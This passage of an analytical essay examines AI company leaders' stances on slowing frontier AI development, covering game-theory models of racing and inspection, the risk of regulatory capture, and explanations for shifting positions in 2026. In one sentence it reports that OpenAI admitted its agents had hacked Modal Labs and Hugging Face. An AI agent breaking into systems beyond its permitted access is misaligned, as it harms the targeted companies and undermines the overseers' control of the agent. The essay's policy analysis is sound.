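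A penalty deters less if inspectors catch a racer only some of the time. Before any penalty, racing is always worth 1 more than slowing, so a penalty of 2 deters racing only if the chance of getting caught is above one half. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to be above 10. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". If so, better inspection may do more for an agreement than harsher punishment.

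The example is much simpler than reality. There are more than two companies, and no authority can punish both American and Chinese ones. The companies also aren't equal, and a joint slowdown suits whoever is ahead. The example's numbers leave out everyone outside the two companies, including the people who would die in a catastrophe or benefit from new medicines.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows as long as the other does, but races for good once the other has raced. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so the truce can last without any penalty if both expect at least a few more rounds. This is less reassuring for AI than for most industries, because the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement might win so completely that there would be no later rounds.

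The biggest omission is how bad a race might be. The example gives each company a score of 2 when both race, but an executive who thinks a race is likely to kill everyone might score that outcome 0. Slowing alone, at 1, would then be better than racing. So the excuse that everyone else is racing gets weaker as the danger grows, unless slowing alone would do nothing to reduce the danger.

Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, so he needs to justify racing. He writes that he founded Anthropic on the idea that it could reduce the total risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Most of his case rests on that claim, which is very hard to test because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic.

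Racing is thus weak evidence that a leader is insincere. Opposing inspections and fines for all companies is much stronger evidence, because a company that wants everyone to slow down should welcome them. By this standard, OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and Brockman's donation count against them more than any training run does. Amodei does better. Mowshowitz quotes him recalling that in 2025 he publicly fought an attempt to block state AI rules when there was no federal law to replace them. He now wants federal law to require evaluators.

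### Who should design the rules?

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but he argues that an industry should never shape its own regulation, because even people with good intentions predictably come to favor their company's interests. He thinks every part of Amodei's plan would help Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. In February, Anthropic dropped its pause promise, which is good evidence that it would make such revisions.

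Karpf also asks who will pay the embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, while one who earns the full amount from Anthropic's own funders isn't independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

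A law could solve part of this by requiring frontier companies to fund evaluators through mandatory fees. The American agency that supervises national banks is funded this way, so a bank can't withdraw money from a supervisor it dislikes. The gap in salaries would remain, and so would the temptation to please a future employer.

Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself has become harder to defend since November, when Amodei asked for binding law and continued liability. Karpf also wants governments to use the powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive toward AI companies. Governments could do this and also pass binding laws, and existing powers have the advantage of not depending on the industry to draft them.

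Both Trump's adviser David Sacks and critics who want more regulation, such as Karpf, make the charge of regulatory capture. One way to test it is to ask which companies each rule would burden most. Anthropic already admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden its rivals more. Anthropic's own version of the waiting period applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". If the law used the same trigger, the leading company would have to wait every time and the others rarely would, so the rule would burden Anthropic most as long as it is ahead. The charge is therefore plausible for some of the plan but wrong for the waiting period, which is the part that matters most for the pace of AI.

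### Why did positions change?

Five explanations are common, and each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Changes follow incidents and jumps in ability, even among people with nothing to sell |
| Competitive position | Leading companies want limits, others resist them, and they swap views when they swap places |
| Audience | The same person says different things to different listeners |
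| Political pressure | Positions follow governments, voters or employees |
| Marketing | Warnings come near product launches and share sales, and cost little |

New evidence best explains the timing of the changes in 2026. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs, as well as Hugging Face, according to Axios. The employees' letter appeared a week later, and Amodei's plan less than two months after that. Geoffrey Hinton and Ursula von der Leyen, who don't sell frontier models, also sounded more alarmed that September.

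But Zuckerberg and Huang saw the same incidents and still rejected a coordinated slowdown. New evidence also can't explain why Altman turned against licensing in 2025 or why Anthropic dropped its pause promise, because both weakened their commitments after models had become more capable.

Competitive position explains the disagreement between Anthropic, which is ahead, and Meta, which is catching up. It also fits Anthropic's reason for abandoning a pause that rivals wouldn't join. It fits the 2023 pause letter less well. The letter covered only systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so a pause would have held OpenAI back while Anthropic, whose models were weaker at the time, caught up. If Amodei were purely self-interested, he should have signed, but he didn't. Musk, who was just starting xAI, did sign, as this explanation predicts. In 2026 he was still behind and endorsed a slowdown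 anyway, though he gave up nothing by doing so.

Altman reversed his position on licensing between a Senate hearing with a Democratic chair and one with a Republican chair, which is the best evidence that the audience affects what leaders say. By September 2026 his message varied less. Within a few days he told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, told *Fortune* that the company had discussed pauses, and publicly backed Amodei's plan. OpenAI's latest essay, *People must remain in control of the future* by Altman and Brockman, still has parts that appeal to different readers. It praises competition, acknowledges each country's stake in having the most capable systems, and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These positions don't contradict each other, since companies can compete within those limits.

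Reports about what people say in private are inconclusive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said executives are more frightened than they sound. Lotz cites reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, an idea that Amodei rejects. Coxon's account suggests fear and the other suggests optimism, but the second is about employees, and the executives Coxon described may not include chief executives.

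Political pressure came from several directions. Anthropic blamed the political climate for its weaker promise in February. Voters showed their hostility to AI in November by rejecting data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The AI committees seem to have noticed this hostility before the election, because only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge.

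Pressure from employees might explain Amodei's September plan. Hundreds of people at Anthropic had signed the July letter, and Coxon had just resigned. But employees were reacting to the same incidents as their bosses, so it is hard to separate the effect of their pressure from the effect of new evidence. Pressure from the White House can't explain the plan, which Trump spent days attacking.

Amodei tries to put this kind of pressure on his competitors. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

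Critics who suspect marketing cite the timing of Anthropic's call in June for a joint brake on AI development. It came within days of the company's confidential filing to sell shares, and shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that he did not think the call was genuine. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement.

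The timing fits, but it proves little, because Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that almost any warning would come near a launch or a sale. Within six months of Giansiracusa's prediction, OpenAI had paused training and Anthropic had postponed it, though both delays were small. Amodei also now wants a strict law, which a publicity campaign wouldn't need.

Some of the warnings are also older than the businesses they supposedly promote. Musk gave his in 2014, nine years before he introduced xAI, and Altman published his in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Such accidents are far less serious than extinction, but the paper shows he was interested in AI safety years before he had a company of his own.

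This is a good reply to the charge that these men invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't fully clear them of commercial motives. Altman co-founded OpenAI within a year of his posts, and presenting it as the careful alternative helped attract staff and money. He had also been worried since 2015, so something other than worry must have turned him against licensing in 2025.

Mixed motives seem likely in most of these cases, but later events could make it possible to tell some of the motives apart. If another company overtakes Anthropic and Amodei still wants limits that would keep Anthropic in second place, competitive position will look like a poor explanation for his views. An easier test comes in January, because Anthropic said it needed the extra weeks to improve security and alignment, and its embedded evaluators could report whether it made those improvements before training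 began.
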